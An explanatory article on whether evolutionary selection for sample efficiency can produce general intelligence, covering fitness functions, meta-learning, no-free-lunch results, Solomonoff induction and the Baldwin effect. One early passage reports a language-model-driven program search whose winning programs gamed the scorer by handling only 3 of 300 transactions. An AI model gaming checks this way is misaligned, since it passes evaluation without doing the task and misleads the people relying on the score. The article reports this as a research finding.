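# Can selection for sample efficiency in evolved systems lead to general intelligence?

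## What does it mean to select for sample efficiency?

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A dog that learns to sit after five treats is more sample-efficient at that task than a dog that needs fifty. Machine-learning researchers use the term mostly for programs, but it applies equally well to animals and people.

Selection can act on sample efficiency when learners differ in it and their offspring inherit the difference. For example, a breeder can breed the rats that learn a maze in the fewest trials, and a programmer can run a thousand simulated learners and copy the ones that needed the least data. Whether enough rounds of selection could produce general intelligence depends on what the breeder or programmer rewards and on what "general intelligence" means.

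### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, which may be animals, robot designs or pieces of code. A fitness function scores the candidates, and the scores determine which ones are copied into the next generation, so nobody has to understand why a candidate is good. The copies differ slightly from their parents, through random changes or through mixing two parents, and the cycle repeats.

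Tairan He and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search*, applied this kind of search to a small part of a learning program, an extra exercise, such as predicting what comes next, that the program trains on alongside its main task. In each generation, they trained a simulated robot with each of 100 candidate exercises and kept the best 25 as parents. They made half of the next 100 by flipping random parts of a parent, a fifth by crossing two parents, a tenth by lengthening or shortening the stretch of experience that the exercise covered, and the rest at random. On a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, the average score of the top five candidates rose from 398 in the first generation to 498 in the seventh. A standard learning method without an extra exercise scored 286.

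Traits spread through a population when the fitness function rewards them, whether or not its designer intended that. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a language model rewrote programs for scheduling transactions. The winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions it was supposed to handle, and the scorer accepted it. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick. So when the goal is as loose as "learns fast", it matters a good deal how the fitness function defines it.

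### Two nested loops

When candidates can learn, change happens in two nested loops. The inner loop is the learning that one individual does during its lifetime, which is the stretch of experience over which it runs and is scored. The outer loop is the slower process, such as evolution, that changes the learner from one generation to the next. In the simplest arrangement, the next generation inherits only the learner's starting design, not what it learned. That design consists of a prior (what the learner assumes before it sees any data) and a learning rule (the procedure by which experience changes the learner).

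*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the two loops with a robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, and the pots may be hidden in a cupboard. Training the robot from scratch in each new home would take too long and might be dangerous. Its makers could instead train it in many practice kitchens, adjusting it after each one so that it gets better at learning new kitchens. The inner loop then learns where a particular family keeps its spices, while the outer loop improves how the robot learns. Researchers call this meta-learning. The task distribution is the range of practice kitchens and how often each one appears. The two loops work the same way whether the outer loop is evolution or, as in much meta-learning, gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections.

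In the formulation of Beck and colleagues, the outer loop uses sample-inefficient learning to make a sample-efficient learner, and the whole procedure takes far more data than ordinary training does. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) reports that letting each simulated robot learn during its lifetime raised the number of test runs about a hundredfold. In the computing time that evolution without learning needed for 199 generations, evolution with learning tested only its first 100 robots and had not yet bred any offspring. The best of those 100 still scored 31.9, against 1.92 for the best robot from the 199 generations. This large difference is evidence for the benefit of learning, but not for the benefit of evolving the ability to learn, because no selection had yet taken place among the robots that learned.

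### Turning sample efficiency into a fitness function

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of data a learner has seen. To select for sample efficiency, one has to squeeze that curve into a single number, and there are two common ways to do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives formulas for both. One is the number of samples a learner needs to pass a threshold:

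$$T_\tau = \min\{t_k : m_k > \tau\}$$

Here $m_k$ is the performance measured after $t_k$ samples, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Lower is better. The other is the area under the learning curve, which adds up performance over the whole lifetime:

$$A = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=2}^{n} (t_j - t_{j-1})\,(m_{j-1} + m_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of measurements. A larger area is better, and dividing it by the length of the lifetime gives the learner's average performance.

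Both sound like reasonable readings of "learns fast", but they can disagree about which learner to copy. Take two invented learners, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Samples seen | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Learner B | 0 | 40 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

With the threshold at 50 per cent, A passes it at the 200-sample check and B only at the 400-sample check, so A has offspring. When the breeder scores by area instead, B has offspring, because it averages 69.5 per cent over its lifetime and A averages 57.5. Both results also depend on settings the breeder chooses. If the breeder raises the threshold to 80 per cent, A never reaches it. If the breeder cuts the lifetime to 400 samples, A wins on area as well, by 46 to 39, so the length of a lifetime can determine what kind of learner evolves.

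This also happens in real searches. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) compared evolved robot bodies after 5 million and 15 million steps of training, and found that the best bodies at the two points were largely different. An earlier method stopped every robot's training at a fixed point, such as 5 million steps, which biased evolution towards fast learners, many of them shaped something like a cheetah.

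Neither score is generally accepted. Researchers have no agreed definition of learning speed, according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An average hides whether a curve rose steadily or fluctuated. Setting a threshold usually requires knowledge of the task, and a learner may cross it once and then fall back. Learning speed and final quality can instead be reported separately. *Comparing lifetime learning methods for morphologically evolving robots* (2022) does this for robots learning to walk, giving the final speed of the best gait and the average number of trials needed to reach a solution. Evolution, however, needs a single ranking. Tairan He and colleagues used the area under the learning curve, which they approximated by averaging the score at five checkpoints between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. They also tried selecting candidates by the score at only the first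 or only the last checkpoint, and judged that the ten candidates with the largest area had better learning curves.

Selecting for sample efficiency also requires deciding whether early mistakes count and what counts as a sample. In the scoring rule that Beck and colleagues set out, the designer may leave the first few attempts of a lifetime out of the score. A learner can then take risks and explore during those attempts without lowering its score, whereas a learner scored from its first attempt has reason to be careful. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separate sample efficiency from adaptation speed, which is improvement per round of training. A program that goes over the same ten photographs a thousand times adapts slowly, but it may be very sample-efficient because it has only seen ten photographs.

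### Search efficiency is something else

Sample efficiency differs from the similarly named search efficiency, which is how few candidates an evolutionary search must test before it finds a good one. Search efficiency describes the outer loop and doesn't measure how much data the winning candidate needs to learn.

Papers about "sample-efficient evolution" often mean that the search itself uses few samples. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) has "Sample-Efficient Program Evolution" in its subtitle, where a sample is one candidate program, written by a language model and then tested. *TurboEvolve* (2026) also uses "sample efficiency" to mean finding good programs with fewer costly model calls and test runs. The resulting program might pack circles into a square without learning anything. Conversely, natural evolution was a very wasteful search, yet it produced animals that can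 learn to avoid a food after one bad meal.

The number of candidates can be a misleading measure of sample efficiency, because some methods use far more tokens per candidate than others. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs of language-model-driven evolution and measured them in tokens. A candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000, because each request included the current program and part of the archive of earlier ones. A program written from the task description alone took about 4,000 to 6,000. Most comparisons had given the two methods equal numbers of candidates, which gave evolution roughly six times as many tokens. With equal tokens and cheating programs removed, evolution's advantage was 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 pairings of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was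 23 to 28 per cent. These margins are probably low, since evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same group, found that the ranking of search methods also changes with the number of runs, and on one task the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

None of this tells against sample-efficient learners. It bears on what it would cost to find them.

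### What counts as general intelligence

There is no shortage of definitions of intelligence, and two of them frame most of the argument here. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats theirs as one of several competing definitions, and notes that they had examined more than 70 others. Their formal version is a weighted sum:

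$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is its expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the simple ones.

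The formula has no term for data, but learning speed still affects the score because a slow learner misses reward while it works out what to do. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the available reward halves with every turn, so an agent that takes ten turns to learn what to do has missed more than 99 per cent of it. They say the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data, but not how much computation it uses.

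Legg and Hutter also ran into the problem of learners A and B. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and stays there, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on. They let each environment determine how much early and late rewards are worth, which avoids choosing one lifetime for all environments.

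François Chollet puts efficiency at the centre. For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, skill is only the product of intelligence, and a developer can buy any amount of it with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns what it has into new skill. In outline, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

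and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives on the way, so a repeated example does not count against a learner that had already absorbed it. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the right behaviour in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. A system that arrives with the answers scores poorly, however well it performs.

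Chollet's definition makes sample efficiency part of intelligence, while under Legg and Hutter's it is one of the things that help an agent do well. Legg and Hutter want a single scale for every possible agent, whereas Chollet holds that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks, even for people. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

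For an evolutionary search, the important difference is in the denominator of Chollet's formula. A fitness function that counts samples within a lifetime penalises the learner for experience but not for priors. The outer loop can then raise the score either by improving how the learner learns or by building knowledge of the tasks into its design at birth. Chollet suggests that one could build intelligent systems by optimising a computable approximation of his formula. Unlike the fitness functions described above, such a score would penalise both priors and experience.

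As a working definition that draws on each side, general intelligence is the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including ones unlike those met before.

### Three separate claims

The claim that selection for sample efficiency can lead to general intelligence may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that some outer loop that rewards sample efficiency could in principle produce a general intelligence, given enough time and the right tasks. In *AI-GAs*, a proposal for algorithms that generate AI automatically, Clune (2019) points out that Darwinian evolution produced the human mind from very simple beginnings, and calls this an existence proof. It is a good existence proof for outer loops in general, but a less direct one for sample efficiency, because natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, and favored quick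 learning only where it helped with those.

Even if selection for sample efficiency can produce general learners, it may not favour them over narrow ones, since a learner can also become quick by assuming in advance that the world looks like its training tasks. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) describes ordinary deep-learning systems as slow but general, and the meta-trained networks it studied as fast but specialised.

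The last claim is that the route is practical, which depends on how it compares with other ways of building AI. Clune says natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open how much a well-designed search could reduce this. Even a large reduction might not be enough if ordinary training with the same computing power would reach general intelligence sooner.

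## Does rewarding fast learning favour general learners or narrow ones?

A learner can need little data because it already knows the answer, because it considers few answers possible, or because it learns well across many kinds of task. In Twenty Questions, for example, a guesser asks yes-or-no questions to identify the animal a host has in mind. A guesser who needs few questions may have overheard the answer, may know that this host always picks one of the same eight animals, or may be good at finding questions that halve the remaining possibilities, whatever the animal.

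The number of questions a guesser needs doesn't show whether the guesser is skilled or already knows something about the answer. A clumsy guesser who tries the host's eight favourite animals one at a time needs a little over four questions on average, and a perfect guesser choosing among sixteen animals needs four. Anyone who bred guessers by that score would rate these two almost equally, and would rate a guesser who had overheard the answer above both. Only a change of host would separate them. Selection for sample efficiency has the same problem, because counting samples rewards inborn answers and short lists of possibilities as readily as general learning.

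### No free lunch

Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 would say 5. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that the formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ also gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for $t = 1$ to $4$, but gives 29 for $t = 5$. Both answers fit the data equally well. People choose 5 because their prior, which they hold before seeing any data, favours simple patterns.

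The no-free-lunch theorems turn this into a general limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. In the better known one, which David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems. This is because for every problem in which an unseen example has the label the learner predicts, there is an otherwise identical problem in which it has the opposite label. In the other version, every learner does badly on some task that another learner performs perfectly.

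Some people have concluded from the no free lunch theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible, in which case no selection process could produce it. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI safety, replies that the theorems hold only over the complete set of possible sequences, almost all of which are noise. By a bound that Goldblum and colleagues give, at most one string in 512 has a description even ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real data are much more compressible. To test how far different kinds of data share the same regularities, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as records of flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks provably generalised well, although the tables had no spatial structure. They also found that choosing among even a large number of learning algorithms by their performance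 on withheld data caused little overfitting, which is encouraging for outer loops.

So the theorems allow for a learner that does well on most tasks that occur in the real world. But they imply that any fast learner is fast because its prior matches its tasks, and that it must be slower on other tasks.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports a public dispute over how much this matters. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. He argued that a general architecture could still, in theory, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That may well be right, but sample efficiency means learning from little data, and a system that could eventually learn anything might still need a lot of data to do so.

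### The task distribution becomes the prior

If priors decide which tasks a learner is fast at, what prior will an outer loop produce? Ortega and colleagues worked this out for prediction. In their set-up, each lifetime begins with a random draw of a task $\theta$ from the task distribution, in which it has probability $P(\theta)$. The learner then sees a sequence of observations from that task and predicts each one before it arrives. Its penalty is the log loss, which is small when the learner gave a high probability to what happened and large when it gave a low one. The strategy with the lowest average penalty over all tasks is

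$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything the learner has seen so far and $x_t$ is the next observation. The learner behaves as if it held a list of all the training tasks, updated the probability of each by Bayes' rule, and averaged their predictions. Each task's initial probability is its share of the training distribution. Any other way of predicting would score worse on average, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the learner.

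Whether rewarding fast learning favours general or narrow learners depends heavily on the mix of tasks, as an example with coins shows. If a learner trains on coins whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, its best estimate of the chance of another head after three in a row is 80 per cent. If a second learner trains on coins of which 99 in 100 are fair and the rest have two heads, its best estimate after the same three tosses is 54 per cent. Each learner is optimal for the coins it trained on. If both are then given a coin with two tails, the first learner will put the chance of heads at 8 per cent after ten tosses. The second will rule out two heads, conclude that the coin is fair, and keep predicting 50 per cent however many tails it sees.

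Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 kinds of task whose optimum they could calculate exactly. Ten involved prediction, and four involved choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on lifetimes of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost exactly like the calculated optimum. When the researchers also compared the networks' memories with the ideal learner's, they found that the ideal learner could closely reproduce the networks' memory states and outputs. The reverse didn't always hold, probably because the networks kept needless detail. For example, a network might store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different memories, though only the number of heads matters.

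The order in which learners pick up patterns provides further support. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* reports that ordinary networks learned the strongest pattern in a task first and the weaker ones later, while meta-trained networks learned nearly all of them at once, as Bayesian inference would.

All these networks were trained by gradient descent in the outer loop. The mathematical result describes the best possible learner, however it is found, so an evolutionary search that used the same score would have the same optimum. Mikulik and colleagues note that reaching it requires the optimum to lie within the search space and training to converge on it, and neither is certain for complex tasks. For learners that act and collect rewards, the optimum is the learner with the highest expected total reward over the task distribution, so selecting for it is close to selecting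 for the area under the learning curve.

If the outer loop succeeds completely, it produces a learner whose prior is exactly as broad as its training tasks. The learner is as sample-efficient as possible within that range, but efficiency outside it does not raise the score.

### How many tasks a learned bias needs

An outer loop uses only a sample of the tasks in the distribution. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) asked how large that sample must be before a bias learned on some tasks helps with new ones. He represented a learner's bias by its hypothesis space, the set of rules it can choose from. In handwriting recognition, for instance, a first stage that straightens each character and corrects its size is a useful bias for all characters. A system that learned to recognise only the letter A might learn a bias that helps only with that letter.

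Baxter's bounds contain the number of tasks, $n$, and the number of examples of each task, $m$. Take a neural network in which all tasks share a stage with $W$ adjustable weights, and this stage reduces every input to $k$ features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is enough to have

$$n \approx \frac{W}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad m \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(k + \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

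where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap between performance in training and performance on new tasks. With 10,000 shared weights and 10 features, the bracket falls from 10,010 for a single task to 110 for a hundred tasks and 20 for a thousand. Once the shared stage is in place, a new task needs only about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples. That is a large gain in sample efficiency, and the outer loop pays for it in tasks. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first formula asks for about a million of them.

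The formulas are upper bounds, so fewer tasks may be enough. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it successfully to learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, which is Baxter's word for the task distribution. It also applies only to average error, so the learner may still do very badly on some tasks. If the average error is 2 per cent, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 20 per cent. Baxter also notes that the best hypothesis space for sample efficiency is the smallest one that contains good solutions to all, or nearly all, of the environment's problems. A broader space needs more samples and brings no benefit in that environment. Selection for sample efficiency therefore favours narrower learners wherever they can handle the tasks.

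### What generality costs

A bound from Ortega and colleagues can be used to estimate how strong that push is. Over a lifetime, the ideal learner's total log loss is at most $\log_2 (1/P(\theta))$ bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, where $P(\theta)$ is the prior probability the learner gives the task. A learner that gives a task a prior probability of one-eighth therefore loses at most three extra bits, and one that gives it a thousandth loses at most about ten.

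Suppose there are 1,024 possible tasks, eight of them familiar, and each sample gives one bit of information. A specialist considers only the eight familiar tasks. A second learner spreads its prior evenly over all 1,024, and a third puts half its prior on the eight and spreads the other half over all 1,024.

| Learner | Samples on a familiar task | Samples on any other task |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3 | never learns it |
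| Even prior | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed prior | about 4 | 11 |

The mixed learner in effect uses its first sample to find out whether the task is one of the usual eight. It then needs three more samples if it is, and ten more if it isn't. Generality therefore adds about one sample on familiar tasks. If the learner reserves only 1 per cent of its prior for the full range, it needs only about a hundredth of a sample extra on familiar tasks, but about 17 samples in total on the others.

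The same trick works with any broad prior. Giving it half the weight adds at most one bit of loss, however many tasks it covers. So when learning speed is measured in samples, the argument that fast learners must be narrow is weaker than it first looks.

Even a one-sample difference is enough to decide which learner breeds, though, so the specialist always wins if unfamiliar tasks never occur. If they do occur, and a failure uses up the specialist's whole lifetime of 100 samples, the mixed learner has the better average once more than about 1.1 per cent of tasks are unfamiliar. With lifetimes of 20 samples, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. With lifetimes of 11 samples or fewer, the mixed learner never does better, because it has no time left to use what it has learned. The even prior beats the mixed one only if more than six in seven tasks are unfamiliar.

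Selection may still favour specialists when mixed learners have the better average. For example, a breeder might score each candidate on its own random draw of 20 tasks, with one task in 50 unfamiliar on average. If each failure counts as 100 samples, mixed learners average about 4.1 samples per task and specialists about 4.9. But two-thirds of the specialists meet no unfamiliar task and average exactly 3, which no mixed learner can match. If half the population are specialists, about a third of all candidates average 3, so a breeder who keeps the best quarter will usually keep only specialists. Scoring each candidate on more tasks, or giving more weight to every candidate's rare failures, would reduce this effect.

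Being able to learn more tasks increases the computation needed more than the number of samples. A learner that checks every possible task against the data has 128 times as many to check with 1,024 tasks as with eight. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tasks, while the work grows in proportion to the number itself. Thirty samples can single out one task among a billion, but a learner that checked the tasks one by one would have a billion to check. Practical learners avoid most of this work by taking shortcuts, but each shortcut is another assumption about which tasks will turn up. A fitness function that counts only samples does not penalise the extra computation. In an animal, a larger search takes time and energy, so natural selection can penalise it even when it saves samples.

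### The ideal general learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a prediction method, now called Solomonoff induction, that takes the broad prior to its limit by considering every pattern a computer could generate. The learner treats each program as a possible explanation of the data, gives it a prior weight of $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the program's length in bits, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. A task's weight is roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program. Legg and Hutter use the same weighting in their measure of intelligence.

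This learner is both general and sample-efficient. Its total squared prediction error over an endless sequence stays below a constant multiple of $K$. If a 500-bit program can generate the task, the learner's total error is at most proportional to 500, and its predictions eventually become almost perfect. The limit depends on the programming language chosen at the start, which matters little over an endless sequence but could matter a great deal in a short lifetime.

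No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because none can calculate $K$ in general. So Solomonoff induction shows that generality and sample efficiency are compatible in principle, but an outer loop can produce only approximations to it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes one approach, meta-training neural networks on data generated by universal Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers that can run any program. In practice, the programs must have a limited length and running time. The results suggest that training on such data can teach networks widely applicable ways of predicting.

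In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied learners whose average log loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount $\eta$. The extra prediction error is also only of order $\eta$ when averaged over the training distribution, but it can be as large as $\eta/w$ on a single task with weight $w$. Li and Teng proved that no better bound is possible.

Their proof shows how such a weakness can go unnoticed. A learner might predict perfectly except after one particular opening, which occurs in one lifetime in a million and makes it guess at random for 10,000 steps. The flaw adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss, yet the learner makes 10,000 random guesses on a task that always begins with that opening. In an evolving population, noise in the scores would easily mask a difference of 0.01 bits, so selection would have almost no effect on the flaw. Li and Teng see such flaws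 as an explanation of why AI systems can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare kinds of task.

### Can evolution find general solutions anyway?

The argument so far gives no reason to expect an outer loop to find a learner broader than its tasks. Frank (2026) offers one in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, drawing on recent work on large neural networks. He treats natural selection as a learning algorithm in which the connections that regulate an organism's genes are the adjustable parameters, past environments are the training data, and new environments are the test. For example, an animal's nervous system might memorise the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might generalise by recognising what snakes have in common.

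As a neural network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, departs from older statistical theory, which predicted that a system with too many parameters would memorise its data instead of generalising. Frank combines several explanations for the second fall. A very large system can fit the past in many ways, and the simple, smooth solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so a search is more likely to find one. Spare parameters also help the system separate real patterns from chance ones, and they spread its errors thinly, so one unusual environment does less harm.

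If this carries over to biology, organisms with more complex gene regulation should have more general solutions. Frank predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than yeast. He also expects old regulatory circuits to generalise better than recent ones, because double descent occurs over the course of learning as well as with size. (Arguments from limits on genome size run the other way, since a small genome has less room to memorise.)

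The article reports no new data. Its predictions would be hard to test cleanly, because yeast and bacteria differ in much besides the complexity of their gene regulation. Part of the theory concerns gradient descent, which tends towards smooth solutions; mutation and selection may not. The theory has some independent support from *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015), which found that evolution can overfit past environments much as a learning program overfits its data, and that conditions that reduce overfitting in machine learning also help evolution to generalise. Frank cites earlier work by Parter and colleagues, in which circuits that evolved under varying conditions coped with new ones.

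Frank's mechanism explains which solution evolution will find among many that have performed about equally well. This is a weakness when selection is for sample efficiency, because a specialist can outperform a more general learner. In the example of the 1,024 tasks, the specialist is one sample faster than the mixed learner on every familiar task, so a score that rewards speed favours the specialist. Frank's mechanism could matter more when the specialist's advantage is very small, as it is over the learner that reserves only 1 per cent of its prior for unfamiliar tasks.

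This kind of generality is also limited. Recognising snakes in general helps an animal with a new species of snake, but it doesn't ensure that the animal can learn to use a tool.

### What "broad enough" must mean

One way to favour general learners is to widen the task distribution until memorising it is impractical, so that general learning becomes the easiest way to score well. In a simple example from Ortega and colleagues, an agent trained in one maze learns the route through it, while an agent trained in a broad class of mazes learns how to explore a new one.

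Rewarding fast learning across many tasks selects against learners that specialise in a few of them, but it can still favour a narrow learner if the tasks are all alike. If a million tasks are equally likely, even the ideal learner needs about 20 bits of information to identify one, and a specialist in eight of them fails almost every time. But all million tasks could be mazes. The learner that needs the fewest resources would then be a maze specialist, which may be very good at mazes and unable to learn anything else. In theory, then, the number of tasks is the wrong measure of breadth. Experiments on neural networks provide evidence about how much breadth helps in practice.

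Li and Teng provide a better one. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any task becomes more common after training than it was in training. The extra error that results is then at most of order

$$\log C + C\eta$$

The first term arises because the learner expected other tasks, and it applies even to an ideal learner. The second comes from the learner's imperfections. Suppose a task made up one-millionth of training and later makes up one-thousandth of what the learner encounters. Then $C$ is 1,000 and the first term is about 10. With $\eta$ at 0.01, the second term is also 10. If that task becomes the only one the learner encounters, the first term rises only to about 20, but the second rises to 10,000. If the task never occurred in training, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

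By this measure, a distribution is broad enough if every task that will matter later makes up a reasonable share of it. That condition is demanding and hard to reconcile with a definition of general intelligence that includes tasks unlike those the system has met before.

One way around this is to generate training tasks with random programs, so that every computable task has some chance of appearing. But tasks that require long programs are very unlikely to appear. A task whose shortest program has 100 bits gets a weight of about $2^{-100}$, so training will almost certainly never include it, and the term $\eta/w$ becomes extremely large.

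The other way is to rely on the structure that different tasks share. If unfamiliar tasks consist of familiar parts, a learner may cope with combinations it has never met. Goldblum and colleagues give some reason to hope for this, since they found that real data from very different fields had simplicity in common. But the Bayesian result doesn't establish that this will work, because it depends on what the world is like and on how the particular learner extends what it knows. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's behaviour on inputs absent from training depends on how well the network itself generalises. They knew of no adequate formal language for describing what a set of tasks must be like to produce a given ability.

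The evidence from small networks is mixed. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20 steps, and the networks still predicted well at 30. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model's performance got worse as sequences grew beyond the training length. A longer sequence is also less novel than a new kind of task. The usual tests don't involve much more novelty. In Hoppmann and Scholz's scheme, the test tasks are left out of training but come from the same distribution. For example, a system that has learned to tell cats from dogs might have to tell cats from horses. Passing such a test is good evidence that the system has learned to learn about animals in pictures, but it doesn't show that the system can learn other kinds of task.

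A learner also has no particular reason to notice when it is outside its distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain they were. The second coin learner did this when it mistook a two-tailed coin for a fair one. The paper describes changes to meta-training that made agents respond differently when they lacked knowledge, at least in simple decision tasks. This could help, because a learner that recognises an unfamiliar situation can switch to a broader, slower search, as the mixed learner does after its first question.

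A breeder could reward generality directly by scoring candidates on kinds of task that their ancestors never met. This would penalise candidates that rely on inborn answers or short lists of possibilities. But once those tasks affect which candidates breed, they become part of the task distribution, and later generations can specialise in them. The breeder then has to keep finding new kinds of task, and the learners can adapt to the regularities in whatever process supplies them.

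## When does evolution produce learning instead of instinct?

An instinct is a behaviour that an animal doesn't have to learn. For example, a spider can build a web soon after hatching, without practice. If sample efficiency means needing little experience, instinct is the extreme case, because the animal performs well with no experience. Selection for learning in fewer trials could therefore eliminate learning. Whether it does depends largely on how long the right behaviour stays the same.

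### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a simple simulation to show how evolution can use learning and then replace it. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. The network is useful only if all 20 are right, so a network with 19 right connections is no more useful than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, which sets it correctly, sets it wrongly or leaves it open to learning. An organism lives for 1,000 trials. In each trial it sets its learnable connections at random, and it stops changing them once it finds the right combination.

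The fitness function is

$$F = 1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials left over when the organism succeeds. An organism born with the right network scores 20, one that succeeds halfway through its lifetime scores 10.5, and one that never succeeds scores 1. So the function rewards sample efficiency, in the sense of reaching a threshold in as few trials as possible.

Without learning, evolution has nothing to go on. A random set of 20 inborn connections has one chance in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, of being right, and all the wrong sets score the same. Hinton and Nowlan's evolutionary search never solved the problem this way. But an organism with 10 correct and 10 learnable connections has only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations to try. Its chance of finding the right one in its lifetime is

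$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

Each further connection that a gene sets correctly halves the number of combinations. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the average fitness that results when all the other connections are inborn and correct:

| Learnable connections | Combinations to try | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
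| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.39 |
| 1 | 2 | almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20 |

Learning lets evolution move gradually toward a fitness peak that would otherwise be isolated. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on their simulation, explains that part of the right set of genes would be useless on its own, but learning gives it value. Offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned. But organisms born with more correct connections finish learning sooner and have more offspring, so over generations inborn settings replace learned ones. This is the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

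The search starts slowly. At first, half of all genes are learnable, a quarter are correct and a quarter are wrong. One wrong gene makes success impossible, and only about 3 organisms in 1,000 have no wrong genes. Harvey calculates that more than half of all runs begin without any successful organisms. Successful organisms typically appear between the fifth and fifteenth generations, with almost 20 times the fitness of the rest, and their descendants quickly take over.

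Learning reduces the number of organisms that evolution needs. Twenty generations of 1,000 produce 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible networks. But those organisms can use up to 20 million trials, about twenty times the number of possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial is much faster and takes much less energy than producing a new organism, which is true of animals. In a computer search, the trials may take up most of the computation, and on a problem like this one learning would then add more computation than it saved.

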